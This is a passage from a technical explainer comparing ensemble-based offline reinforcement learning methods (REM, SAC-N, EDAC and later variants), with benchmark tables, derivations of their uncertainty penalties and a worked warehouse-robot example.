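- DQN with a newer optimizer, Adam, which the remaining methods also use
- Ensemble-DQN, in which every head has its own target, as in bootstrapped DQN
- Averaged Ensemble-DQN, in which all heads learn from one target based on their average
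- QR-DQN, which outputs 200 quantiles of the possible returns for every action

QR-DQN has the same architecture as REM, but the spread of its outputs describes randomness in the returns, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

| Offline method | Median score, as many updates as online DQN | Games above online DQN | Median score, five times as many updates | Games above online DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
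| DQN, original | 74.4% | 10 | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN with Adam | 104.6% | 39 | 111.9% | 41 |
| Ensemble-DQN | 92.5% | 26 | 111.0% | 39 |
| Averaged Ensemble-DQN | 88.6% | 24 | 112.1% | 43 |
| QR-DQN | 115.0% | 44 | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 103.7% | 35 | 123.8% | 49 |

With the longer training, REM had the highest median and beat the fully trained online DQN in 49 of the 60 games, although it never chose an action during training. This was striking because most papers at the time reported that standard methods fail offline.

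The table also shows that little of the improvement came from having an ensemble. Changing the optimizer to Adam raised the median of a single DQN by 28.5 points, and REM added another 11.9. The two plain ensembles were no better than the single DQN with Adam. With the shorter training, REM scored slightly below that single DQN and well below QR-DQN.

REM's lead over Averaged Ensemble-DQN is the team's main evidence that random mixing helps. But Averaged Ensemble-DQN corrects each head's own error, while REM corrects only the error of the mixture, so the gap could come from either the random mixing or this difference in training.

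The scores also depended on testing the offline agents in the games. Their performance got worse after a certain number of updates, so Agarwal and colleagues tested them at regular intervals and reported the best result. They acknowledge that a truly offline learner would have to use the data alone to decide when to stop training.

### A log that spans a learner's whole history

The team attributed the success of standard methods to the size and diversity of the data, and ran two more experiments on these factors. In the first, they trained REM and QR-DQN on randomly selected whole trajectories from five games. With at least 10% of the data, both methods still roughly matched the online DQN on most of the games. With 1%, performance collapsed, and in some runs the loss diverged.

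The second experiment used only the first 20 million frames of each log, recorded while the online agent was still playing poorly. On most games, both methods outperformed the agent's best policy up to that point.

The data in both experiments is still broad. A random 10% of the trajectories includes some from every stage of training, and the first 20 million frames come from an agent whose policy kept changing. More importantly, the agent that collected the data was a DQN learning online, so its log includes the outcomes of actions that it had overrated and then tried. An offline critic trained on that log has the outcomes of many of the actions it might otherwise overrate, so these results do not show that REM works when such outcomes are missing.

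Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran the more demanding test. On nine Atari games, they trained a DQN partway, froze its policy, and used it to collect 10 million records. In 80% of the episodes, the policy took a random action a fifth of the time, so the data had some variety. REM, again with 200 heads, performed poorly, as did DQN and QR-DQN. QR-DQN did best of the three but still generally scored below the noisy policy that collected the data. Drops in performance coincided with diverging value estimates.

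The amount of data can hardly explain the difference, because these datasets had twice as many records as the 10% selections with which REM had matched the online DQN, although the training settings and games were not identical. The best method was the team's own discrete version of BCQ, which considers only actions that are reasonably likely under the policy that collected the data. On most games, it performed no better than that policy did without the added noise.

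*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which has no algorithm of its own to promote, varied coverage more systematically. It took six small environments and collected data in five ways, including random play, expert play and a learner's full history. Coverage was the number of distinct state-action pairs, relative to the full history. REM, DQN and QR-DQN all needed high coverage to find a good policy. Here are some of the average scores, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best policy found online:

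| Environment and data | DQN | REM | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified *Space Invaders*, full history | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| Simplified *Space Invaders*, random play | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Simplified *Space Invaders*, expert play | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Simplified *Breakout*, full history | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Simplified *Breakout*, expert play | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

In *Space Invaders*, REM learned an excellent policy from random play and almost nothing from expert play. A single DQN showed the same pattern, so averaging 200 heads did not make up for the actions missing from the expert data. Training on a learner's full history did not guarantee a good policy either. In *Breakout*, REM reached only 0.30 with such data, while simple imitation of the recorded actions reached 0.67.

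### The D4RL scores

REM did far worse on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks. An and colleagues ran it on 18 locomotion tasks, one for each combination of three simulated robots and six kinds of dataset. REM's normalized return averaged 6.2, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an online expert scores 100. Standard SAC, which was not designed for offline learning, averaged 16.2, imitation of the recorded actions averaged 49.9, and the team's own SAC-N averaged 84.5.

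The figure of 6.2 needs some caution. REM was designed for games with a short list of possible actions, where the algorithm can compare the values of all the actions directly. The robots' actions are continuous torques, so An and colleagues had to build their own version on top of SAC, and they had developed a competing method. They did try to be fair, testing nine ensemble sizes from 2 to 1,000 and reporting the best result.

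Poor coverage may not be the whole explanation. Six of the tasks use replay data, and three of these, one for each robot, use the final replay buffer of an agent trained to expert level, which is the closest D4RL equivalent of the Atari logs. On those three, REM averaged 27.8, 19.7 and −0.2, while SAC averaged 86.8, 41.1 and 27.9, though the results varied widely between runs.

The adaptation itself may be partly responsible. Standard SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions in the Bellman target. The adapted REM replaces this minimum with a random mixture, which removes SAC's only cautious element.

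Agarwal and colleagues' results on taking the minimum are mixed. In an experiment on three simulated robots, they used replay data from a DDPG agent. TD3, a successor of DDPG that takes the lower of two critics' predictions, learned offline to perform much better than both the agent that had collected the data and offline DDPG. (TD3 makes other changes too, so the minimum may not explain all of the improvement.) But in preliminary tests on five Atari games, random mixtures did substantially better than targets based on the minimum over the heads.

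## SAC-N: taking the lowest of many predictions

REM averages its members' predictions, so a single critic that badly overestimates an action's value still raises the estimate. SAC-N instead takes the lowest prediction from as many as 500 critics, so an action gets a high value only if every critic predicts one. In 2021, An and colleagues found that adding critics was enough to turn SAC, which mostly fails offline, into one of the best offline algorithms of its time.

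### From two critics to N

The rule extends clipped double Q-learning, the technique from online learning that TD3 and SAC use to compute their Bellman targets from the lower of two predictions:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q^-_1(s',a'),\, Q^-_2(s',a')\big)$$

Taking the lower prediction offsets the upward bias that arises when a policy favors actions whose values are overestimated. SAC also uses the lower prediction when it trains the policy. Several offline algorithms had already used the technique, but always alongside another safeguard, so its contribution was unclear.

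Two critics can easily overrate the same action. The warehouse robot's four critics predicted 20, 14, 12 and 6 for the untried right turn, and about 8 for going straight. The lower of the first two predictions for the right turn is 14, so a robot with only those critics turns right. It would go straight with only three of the six possible pairs, those that include the fourth critic. The minimum over all four critics is 6 for the right turn and 7.9 for going straight, so the robot correctly goes straight. If the existing predictions stay the same, adding a critic can lower the minimum but never raise it.

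### One update

For each record in a minibatch, SAC-N samples a next action from the current policy and computes a single target:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q^-_j(s',a') - \tau \log \pi(a'\mid s')\Big), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

Here π(a′|s′) is the probability (or, for continuous actions, the probability density) that the policy gives to the action. The logarithmic term comes from SAC. It is larger for less likely actions, so it rewards the policy for keeping its behavior varied, and τ sets its weight. Each critic i then takes a gradient step to reduce its squared error, (Qᵢ(s,a) − y)². The policy takes a step to increase

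$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s,a) - \tau\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

where 𝒟 is the dataset. Finally, each fixed copy Q⁻ⱼ moves a small fraction of the way toward its critic. With N = 2 this is ordinary SAC.

The record of driving forward in the corridor has a reward of 1. Suppose the policy samples the right turn at the junction, and τ is 0 for simplicity. The lowest prediction for that turn is 6, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. All four critics train toward this target, a choice that later work criticizes because it weakens their independence. The target is still too high, since driving forward and then turning right earns only 2.8. But it is well below the 10 for turning back, so the robot correctly turns back in the corridor.

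The policy step then compares the minimum values at the junction, 7.9 and 6, and shifts probability toward going straight. Once the policy goes straight, the target for driving forward becomes 1 + 0.9 × 7.9 = 8.11, close to the correct 8.2. For continuous actions, such as a robot's torques, the policy step uses the gradient of whichever critic gives the lowest value at the sampled action.

### Why the minimum acts as a penalty

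SAC-N penalizes disagreement without computing a standard deviation. To see why, suppose the N predictions for a state-action pair are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ. Each prediction is then m + σzⱼ, where zⱼ is a standard Gaussian draw, and the lowest prediction is m plus σ times the lowest zⱼ. By symmetry, the lowest of the N standard Gaussian draws is, on average, as far below zero as the highest is above it.

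How high is the highest draw? Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below x. The values Φ(zⱼ) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the largest of N such numbers averages N/(N + 1). Converting this back gives a first estimate of Φ⁻¹(N/(N + 1)). The estimate is slightly too low because Φ⁻¹ curves upward in this range. An and colleagues use a corrected version from the statistician J. P. Royston (π is here the number 3.14…, not the policy):

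$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{j} Q_j\Big] \approx m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\frac{\pi}{8}}{N-\frac{\pi}{4}+1}\right)\sigma$$

This is a lower confidence bound in which the multiple of the disagreement depends only on N. For N = 2, the fraction is 1.607/2.215 = 0.726, so the multiple is Φ⁻¹(0.726), or about 0.60. The table applies the formula to the robot's two exits. Turning right has a mean of 13 and a disagreement of 5, while going straight has a mean of 8 and a disagreement of 0.07.

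| Critics | Multiple of σ | Expected minimum, right | Expected minimum, straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 10.0 | 7.96 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 5.2 | 7.89 |
| 500 | 3.03 | −2.2 | 7.79 |

Going from 2 critics to 500 lowers the value of the right turn by more than 12 points and that of going straight by less than 0.2. But the multiple of σ grows slowly, and going from 10 critics to 500 only doubles it. Judging by the formula alone, 10 critics with an explicit multiple of 3 would apply the same average penalty with far less computation, though with a rougher estimate of σ.

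The Gaussian assumption matters most for large ensembles, where the minimum depends on rare, extreme predictions. If the predictions were spread evenly over an interval, the minimum could not fall more than 1.73σ below the mean, however many critics there were.

The critics' independence matters more than their number. Suppose every pair of critics has a correlation of ρ because part of each prediction's deviation from m is common to all of them. This shared error moves every prediction up or down equally, so taking the minimum selects only among the parts that differ, and the penalty as a multiple of σ shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the multiple halves, and 500 critics impose a penalty of 1.52σ, about as much as ten independent ones. Here σ includes the shared error, which disagreement within a single ensemble does not reveal.

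Real critics are not independent. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also assumes independence for its algorithm, but concedes that training on shared data correlates the errors, which reduces the effective number of members. SAC-N's critics share their targets as well as their data.

### Random actions against recorded ones

An and colleagues checked whether taking the minimum penalizes unfamiliar actions more. They trained SAC-N with ten critics on data from a mediocre HalfCheetah policy, then measured the penalty (the ensemble mean minus the minimum) for actions from that policy and for uniformly random actions.

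The penalty and the standard deviation were both much larger for the random actions than for the recorded ones throughout training. The two were highly correlated, as the formula predicts. Adding critics widened the gap between the penalties for random and recorded actions.

This confirms that the critics disagree more about actions far from the data. However, the test did not measure the error of any value estimate. Predictions for random actions can be accurate, and the test cannot show whether the random actions with the largest penalties also had the largest errors. Uniformly random torques are also an easy case. A policy is trained to choose actions with high predicted values, and those may be close to the recorded actions, where the critics disagree less.

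### The D4RL scores

The returns were much better evidence that the method works, at least as a way to get a good policy. The main baseline was CQL (conservative Q-learning), the leading method at the time. During training, CQL pushes down the predictions for actions that the current policy favors and pushes up those for recorded actions, whether or not the critics are uncertain. After 3 million training steps, CQL averaged 73.7 on the 18 locomotion tasks, where SAC averaged 16.2 and SAC-N 84.5. The averages over the three robots show where the improvement came from:

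| Data | SAC | CQL | SAC-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 13.5 | 14.0 | 27.0 |
| Mediocre policy | 18.6 | 62.8 | 85.2 |
| Replay data up to the mediocre policy | 2.6 | 69.5 | 81.5 |
| Replay data up to the expert | 51.9 | 91.0 | 94.0 |
| Mediocre and expert policies mixed | 10.3 | 100.3 | 111.3 |
| Expert policy | 0.2 | 104.4 | 107.6 |

On expert data, SAC learned nothing with two critics but slightly outperformed the expert with more. SAC-N's lead over CQL was largest on data from the mediocre policy, where doing well requires departing from the recorded actions. SAC-N departed further than CQL on this data, with actions that covered a wider range of distances from the recorded ones.

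Adding critics does not help every algorithm. An and colleagues also gave CQL up to 100 critics, and its score on Hopper data from the mediocre policy fell from 61.9 to 43.7. CQL already lowers its estimates by other means, so the extra pessimism may have been too much.

The number of critics that SAC-N needed varied a great deal. The reported scores used 10 on HalfCheetah and 20 on most tasks for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, but 200 or 500 on Hopper. Replay data required no more than five on any robot. With Hopper data from the mediocre policy, the change was abrupt:

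| Critics | Multiple of σ in the formula | Normalized return |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 7.3 |
| 500 | 3.03 | 100.3 |

The multiple rises by only a third between 50 and 500 critics, but the policy improves from almost useless to as good as the expert. An and colleagues concluded that SAC-N needs so many critics because they respond too similarly to small changes in the action. Their second algorithm, EDAC, forces the critics to respond differently.

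Training with 500 critics took only about twice as long as SAC because a graphics processor can evaluate the critics in parallel. On a single RTX 3090, 1,000 training steps took 44.1 seconds, compared with 21.4 for SAC and 38.2 for CQL. Memory use rose from 1.3 to 5.1 gigabytes. A full run of 3 million steps would take about 37 hours, compared with 18 for SAC.

SAC-N was less impressive on tasks with a simulated robotic hand. Trained on 25 human demonstrations of turning a pen, it scored 9.5, while CQL scored 35.2 and plain imitation 25.8. An and colleagues suggest that this dataset, which had 5,000 records, may have been too small. On a dataset that mixed demonstrations with the actions of an imitating policy, SAC-N scored 64.1 and CQL 27.2. Nearly all methods scored close to zero on the remaining robotic-hand tasks.

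All of these scores are now historical, and published scores in this field are often not comparable. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many supposedly offline methods were tuned using extensive trial runs in the environment, and the number of runs differs from paper to paper.

For SAC-N, An and colleagues chose N, the number of critics, from 5, 10 and 20 on HalfCheetah and most Walker2d tasks, and from 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 on Hopper. Jackson and colleagues propose defining a method to include a fixed range for every setting, which would make these two different methods. Someone who had only the Hopper data and settled on 50 critics would have learned that this was too few when the robot fell over. Jackson and colleagues recommend reporting how a method's score depends on the number of trial episodes used for tuning, and testing on mazes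 and kitchen tasks as well as locomotion.

Researchers still use SAC-N. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) applied what appears to be the same algorithm, under the name SACN, to simulated flow control. In one environment, policies trained on 10,000 recorded trajectories each from a mediocre and an expert controller clearly outperformed both over 200 test runs. This test did not compare SAC-N with other offline algorithms.

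### Worst cases that no critic predicts

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) identifies a flaw in taking the minimum separately for each action. Suppose the robot reaches two untried doors. One leads to a charging dock worth 10 and the other to a storeroom worth 2, but the log contains no data on which is which. One critic predicts 10 for the first door and 2 for the second, and another predicts the reverse. A policy that picks a door at random is worth 6 according to both critics. SAC-N takes the minimum for each door, gets 2 and 2, and values the policy at 2, even though neither critic predicts that both doors are worth 2.

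Their algorithm, Epistemic Robust SAC, replaces the separate minimums with an uncertainty set 𝒰(s), a collection of plausible lists of Q-values for all the actions in a state. The target uses the list that is worst for the current policy as a whole:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{q\in\mathcal{U}(s')} \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[q(a') - \tau\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big]$$

The shape of the set determines which combinations count as plausible. A box allows every action to take its lowest value at the same time, and Chenreddy and Delage prove that this gives exactly SAC-N. A convex hull allows only weighted averages of the critics' lists, so the worst case is the lowest value that any single critic gives the policy, which is 6 in the example with the doors.

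The third shape is an ellipsoid around the mean list, sized to cover 90% of the critics. If μ is the list of mean predictions, Σ their covariance matrix across critics and Υ the size of the ellipsoid, the worst-case value of a policy π (written as a list of probabilities) is

$$\pi^\top\mu - \Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^\top\Sigma\,\pi}$$

For a policy that always picks the same action, this is the lower confidence bound with a multiple of Υ. For the even mixture of the two doors, the critics' opposite deviations cancel, so the penalty is zero. A hull gives the same value as SAC-N when the policy always picks the same action. Both shapes therefore differ from SAC-N mainly by penalizing mixed policies less. This fits the observation that SAC-N's policies became nearly deterministic earlier in training, often before they had found the best actions.

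The method needs a finite list of actions, so it can't be used on D4RL's robot tasks. Chenreddy and Delage tested it on two small artificial problems, two simple control tasks and five Atari games. The ellipsoid helped most when data were scarce. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a simulated spacecraft, SAC-N scored 69 with 1,000 records, the hull 74 and the ellipsoid 97. A reference policy scores 100. With 100,000 records the scores were 98, 100 and 104. The hull also accounts for correlations between actions, but it scored only five points more than SAC-N on the small dataset, so those correlations alone don't explain the ellipsoid's lead. On one of the artificial problems, SAC-N did slightly better than the ellipsoid with a medium amount of data.

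A further variant replaces the ensemble with an epinet, a network that takes a random index as an extra input and gives a different plausible prediction for each index. Part of the epinet is a fixed random prior, as in the work of Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer. In LunarLander this variant took 0.10 seconds per training epoch, while SAC-N took 0.35.

The Atari results also compare SAC-N with more established methods, such as IQL (implicit Q-learning), a popular baseline that learns its values only from recorded actions.

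| Game | SAC-N | CQL | IQL | Ellipsoid with epinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 58 | 71 | 68 | 66 |
| *Pong* | 78 | 86 | 84 | 83 |
| *Q\*bert* | 54 | 63 | 66 | 64 |
| *Seaquest* | 33 | 47 | 45 | 49 |
| *Hero* | 38 | 52 | 56 | 58 |

SAC-N ranked below CQL and IQL in all five games, although it beat CQL on D4RL, so its rank evidently depends on the kind of task. The figures come from a paper that presents a competing method, and they are based on only three runs per game, with standard deviations of 4 to 8 points. The scores must be normalized, since a game of *Pong* yields at most 21 points. The comparison covers only returns, not how often the ellipsoid and the box contain the true Q-values.

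### Learning how cautious to be

In SAC-N, the number of critics fixes the strength of the penalty before training starts. Werge and colleagues separate the two. Their algorithm, Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation, keeps the ensemble mean and adds a learned multiple κ of the disagreement:

$$y = r + \gamma\big(\bar{Q}^-(s',a') + \kappa\,\delta(s',a')\big)$$

Here δ is the average absolute difference between pairs of predictions, which is less sensitive to extreme predictions than the standard deviation. A negative κ lowers the target below the average prediction, and a positive κ raises it above. For the right turn, the four predictions differ by 7.3 on average, so κ = −0.95 would reproduce the minimum of 6. With κ = −0.5, the target is 9.3 and the robot still turns right. The algorithm separately learns a second multiple, which it uses when training the policy.

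The adjustment rule raises κ a little if most targets in a minibatch lie below the current predictions for the same records, and lowers it if most lie above them.

The experiments were online, with ten critics and 20 updates for every step in the environment. The adaptive method had the highest average return of five algorithms on 10 of 14 simulated robot tasks. SAC-N did worse than the adaptive method on every task, though the gap was tiny on one with a humanoid robot (5,341 against 5,376). SAC-N hardly learned on several others, including one where a one-legged robot has to stand up, on which it scored 0 and the adaptive method scored 935.

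Werge and colleagues attribute the failures of fixed minimums to agents that are too pessimistic to explore. The learned multiples are consistent with this, since the one in the target became negative while the one for the policy usually stayed near zero or became positive. These results do not count against SAC-N offline, where the agent cannot explore and the penalty is meant to discourage untried actions.

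The adaptive rule would be harder to use offline. The vote compares the critics' predictions with targets that contain other predictions, so it checks whether the estimates are consistent with one another. Offline training also lacks the new records that, in online training, provide real rewards for the actions the policy now prefers.

The theory behind the method also shows the limit of a disagreement penalty: a single multiple κ can correct all the estimates only if the bias is proportional to the disagreement. Under the theory's assumptions, κ settles at minus the average bias divided by the average disagreement. If the ensemble mean is 3 too high on average and the average disagreement is 2, then κ = −1.5, and the targets are correct on average. But the same κ applies to every state-action pair. An action that all critics overrate by about 10, with a disagreement of 1, loses only 1.5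 points, while an action whose mean prediction is exactly right, with a disagreement of 8, loses 12.

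## EDAC: forcing the members to differ

An and colleagues designed their second algorithm, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), to avoid SAC-N's need for hundreds of similar critics. It adds a term to the critics' loss that makes them respond differently when the action changes. On the Hopper task where SAC-N used 500 critics, EDAC scored slightly higher with 50. But the added term contains no information about which actions are good, so it is unclear what the extra disagreement measures.

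### Critics that slope the same way

EDAC requires continuous actions, so suppose the warehouse robot now sets the torque on each of its two wheels. Each critic's predictions form a surface over the torques near a recorded pair. The critic's gradient ∇ₐQ is a vector that points in the direction where the prediction rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise.

An and colleagues compared these gradients on Hopper data from the mediocre policy. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For each ensemble size, they took the lowest similarity between any two critics. SAC-N performed badly when this minimum was close to 1, meaning that all the critics' gradients pointed in nearly the same direction. Larger ensembles performed better and had a lower minimum similarity.

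Part of this pattern arises because larger ensembles have more pairs. Two critics form one pair and 500 form 124,750, and the lowest of many values is usually lower than the lowest of a few. The correlation alone therefore does not prove that alignment caused the failures, but some algebra shows how it could.

Start at a recorded action a and move a distance k in the direction w, a vector of length 1. Assume that all critics predict the same value at a, because training has pulled them to the same target, and that their surfaces are flat planes close to a. Critic j then predicts Q(s,a) + k wᵀ∇ₐQⱼ(s,a) for the new action. Only the last part differs between critics, so

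$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q_j(s,a+kw)\big) \approx k^2\, w^\top\, \mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\, w$$

The matrix Var(∇ₐQⱼ) describes how the gradients vary across the ensemble. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the critics' slopes along its eigenvector. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, belongs to the direction w_min in which the slopes vary least.

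Proposition 1 in the EDAC paper limits the disagreement in that direction. It keeps the assumptions above and also assumes that every gradient has length 1. If the lowest cosine similarity between two gradients is 1 − ε, and an action has d components, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q_j(s,a+kw_{\min})\big) \le \frac{1}{d}\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,k^2\,\varepsilon$$

The proof bounds the sum of the eigenvalues. For gradients of length 1, this sum is 1 − ‖ḡ‖², where ḡ is the average gradient. Every pair has a similarity of at least 1 − ε, so ‖ḡ‖² is at least 1 − ε(N − 1)/N, and the sum is at most ε(N − 1)/N. The smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed the average eigenvalue, which is this sum divided by d.

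So if ε is small, the policy can move along w_min with hardly any penalty. This result concerns small steps away from the data, which the earlier comparison between recorded and random torques did not test. It is less exact for real critics, whose gradients differ in length, so two critics that slope in the same direction can still differ in steepness.

### An example with two wheels

Suppose three critics all predict 10 for a recorded pair of torques, and the robot evaluates an action with 2 more units of torque on the first wheel.

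| | Aligned critics | Critics 120 degrees apart |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | (1, 0), (0.98, 0.2), (0.98, −0.2) | (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87) |
| Average gradient | (0.99, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Variance of slopes, first wheel | 0.00009 | 0.5 |
| Variance of slopes, second wheel | 0.027 | 0.5 |
| Predictions after the change | 12, 11.96, 11.96 | 12, 9, 9 |
| Ensemble mean | 11.97 | 10 |
| Minimum | 11.96 | 9 |

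The aligned critics barely disagree, so their minimum rises from 10 to 11.96 and the policy adds the torque. Their lowest similarity is 0.92, so ε is 0.08 and Proposition 1 gives a bound of 0.027k². The actual variance along the first axis is 300 times smaller, so the bound can be very loose.

With gradients 120 degrees apart, the variance is 0.5 in every direction, including those between the two axes. Whichever way the robot changes the torques, at least one critic's estimate falls, so the minimum across the critics falls too. The recorded action becomes a local peak of that minimum, and the policy stays there.

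Spreading the gradients also removes the slope that the critics had in common. The aligned critics all predicted that more torque on the first wheel would help, while the slopes of the other three average to zero. If the true value with the extra torque is 12, that prediction was correct and the robot misses an improvement, but if it is 8, the ensemble has lost a shared error. The gradients in the right-hand column are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one holds.

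### The loss term

In every direction, the variance is at least k²λ_min. The most direct remedy would therefore be to make λ_min as large as possible at the recorded actions. But the usual ways of computing an eigenvalue take many iterations, and An and colleagues found it inefficient to train networks through all of them. They maximize the sum of the eigenvalues instead. This sum, the total variance, equals 1 − ‖ḡ‖², and for gradients of length 1

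$$\lVert\bar g\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j\neq l}\cos\big(\nabla_a Q_j,\nabla_a Q_l\big)$$

Maximizing the total variance is therefore the same as minimizing the cosine similarities between pairs of critics. EDAC adds their sum to each critic's squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q_i(s,a)-y\big)^2 + \frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq l}\cos\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a),\nabla_a Q_l(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

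EDAC keeps SAC-N's policy step and its target y, which is the same minimum for all critics. The weight η sets the strength of the diversification, and η = 0 gives SAC-N. With 500 critics the sum has almost 250,000 terms, but a program can compute it from the sum of the normalized gradients, so the computation grows only in proportion to N.

A large total variance does not guarantee a large λ_min. Suppose four critics have the gradients (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0). These average to zero, so the total variance has its maximum value of 1. But the gradients differ only in the component for the first wheel, so λ_min is 0. An and colleagues argue that sufficient diversification spreads the gradients evenly over all directions, which would make every eigenvalue 1/d. An even spread does maximize the total variance, but this example shows that an uneven spread can reach the same maximum.

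EDAC acts on the slopes of the predictions, and acting on the predictions themselves worked much worse. In a test on expert data from Walker2d, the team instead rewarded the variance of the predictions at recorded actions. With a weak reward, the Q-values grew until they overflowed, and with stronger rewards, the critics drastically underestimated the values. The best of these policies earned a raw return of 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC.

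| Method | Disagreement, recorded actions | Disagreement, random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reward, weight 100 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Variance reward, weight 200 | 10.6 | 15.1 |
| EDAC | 1.2 | 10.5 |

Rewarding the variance made the critics disagree about all actions, so a penalty on disagreement also penalized the recorded ones. EDAC barely penalized the recorded actions but heavily penalized random ones. Its loss term is also bounded, since a cosine cannot fall below −1.

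### Similar scores from far fewer critics

On the 18 D4RL locomotion tasks, EDAC averaged 85.2 and SAC-N 84.5. The difference is small, and on random data EDAC did slightly worse (23.4 against 27.0). EDAC's main advantage was its smaller ensemble. It used 10 critics on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and 50 on Hopper, where SAC-N had used 200 or 500. When An and colleagues searched for the smallest ensemble that performed about as well, fewer than 50 critics were enough on Hopper.

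With 50 critics, EDAC took 30.8 seconds and used 1.8 gigabytes of memory for 1,000 training steps, about 30% less time and 65% less memory than SAC-N with 500 critics. *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks* (2025), which builds on EDAC, still describes it as computationally demanding, citing the number of critics it uses on Hopper and the recommended 3 million updates.

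The clearest evidence that the loss term works comes from a test that used 50 critics throughout and varied only η. The last column gives the scores of plain imitation for comparison.

| Hopper data | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 5 | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Mediocre policy | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 | 54.1 |
| Replay data up to the mediocre policy | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 | 16.6 |
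| Replay data up to the expert | 105.6 | 105.4 | 106.3 | 19.9 |
| Mediocre and expert policies mixed | 46.9 | 110.7 | 109.8 | 53.9 |
| Expert policy | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 | 107.7 |

On expert data, 50 critics failed completely without diversification but outperformed the expert with η = 1. The diversification term was unnecessary on replay data, perhaps because that data contains a wider variety of actions. On random data, every positive value of η that the team tried made the policy worse. The reported score for that task therefore uses η = 0, which makes it a SAC-N score with fewer critics. An offline learner couldn't discover that this dataset requires a different setting, because it has no environment in which to test its policies.

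*Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern on narrow Hopper datasets that included expert data, where its ensemble of critics became overconfident about actions outside the data. The paper suggests that methods such as EDAC can reduce this problem, but that they also lower performance on other datasets and require more computation.

EDAC also did much better than SAC-N when trained on the 25 human demonstrations of turning a pen with the simulated robotic hand. It scored 52.1 with 20 critics, while SAC-N scored 9.5 with 100. CQL's original paper reports a slightly higher score of 55.8, which An and colleagues could not fully reproduce. EDAC's lead over SAC-N was smaller (68.2 against 64.1) on the dataset that mixed demonstrations with data from a policy trained to imitate them.

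The pen result is hard to explain by disagreement in every direction. The hand has 24 degrees of freedom, but the gradients of 20 critics can vary around their average in at most 19 directions. Around each recorded action, the linear approximation therefore gives no disagreement in at least five directions. The result also required η = 1,000, whereas the locomotion tasks used at most 5. Such a strong term may have helped mainly by keeping the policy near the few recorded movements.

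### What the added disagreement measures

Chenreddy and Delage write that diversity among the critics improved uncertainty estimation in experiments. But as with SAC-N, An and colleagues measured only the returns and the spread of the critics' predictions, not the errors in those predictions.

In the ideal case EDAC aims for, disagreement depends only on distance. If the gradients have length 1 and spread evenly over all directions, every eigenvalue is 1/d, and the formula for the variance becomes

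$$\sigma(s,a+kw) \approx \frac{k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For two wheels and a step of 2 units, this gives 1.41 in any direction. The formula doesn't use the rewards in the dataset. Suppose the critics can predict the value of one change of torque well because it resembles many recorded cases from similar states, while an equally large change in another direction resembles nothing in the data. Ideal diversification assigns both changes the same disagreement. But the ensemble was originally meant to restrain the agent only where its predictions are uncertain, not everywhere outside the data.

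A trained EDAC ensemble differs from this ideal. The squared error also shapes the slopes, especially where the data contain several nearby actions with different labels. The cosine term ignores the length of the gradients, so the disagreement is larger where the critics predict steep changes in value. The disagreement therefore still contains some information from the rewards, but a larger η reduces that information's influence on the directions of the slopes.

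The Hopper results fit this account. If strong diversification mainly penalizes distance, it should do little harm when the data contain excellent actions and a lot when they do not. Raising η from 1 to 5 made no real difference on the three datasets that include expert-level behavior. On the other three, scores fell toward or below the level of imitation. An and colleagues also conclude that a larger η can make the policy more conservative, which is undesirable when the data come from a poor policy.

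EDAC does more than imitate, though. On replay data collected up to expert level, it scored 106.3 with η = 5, while imitation scored 19.9. Imitation copies the bad actions in a mixed dataset along with the good ones, but a critic can distinguish them even if it learns little about anything in between.

### Evidence from classifiers

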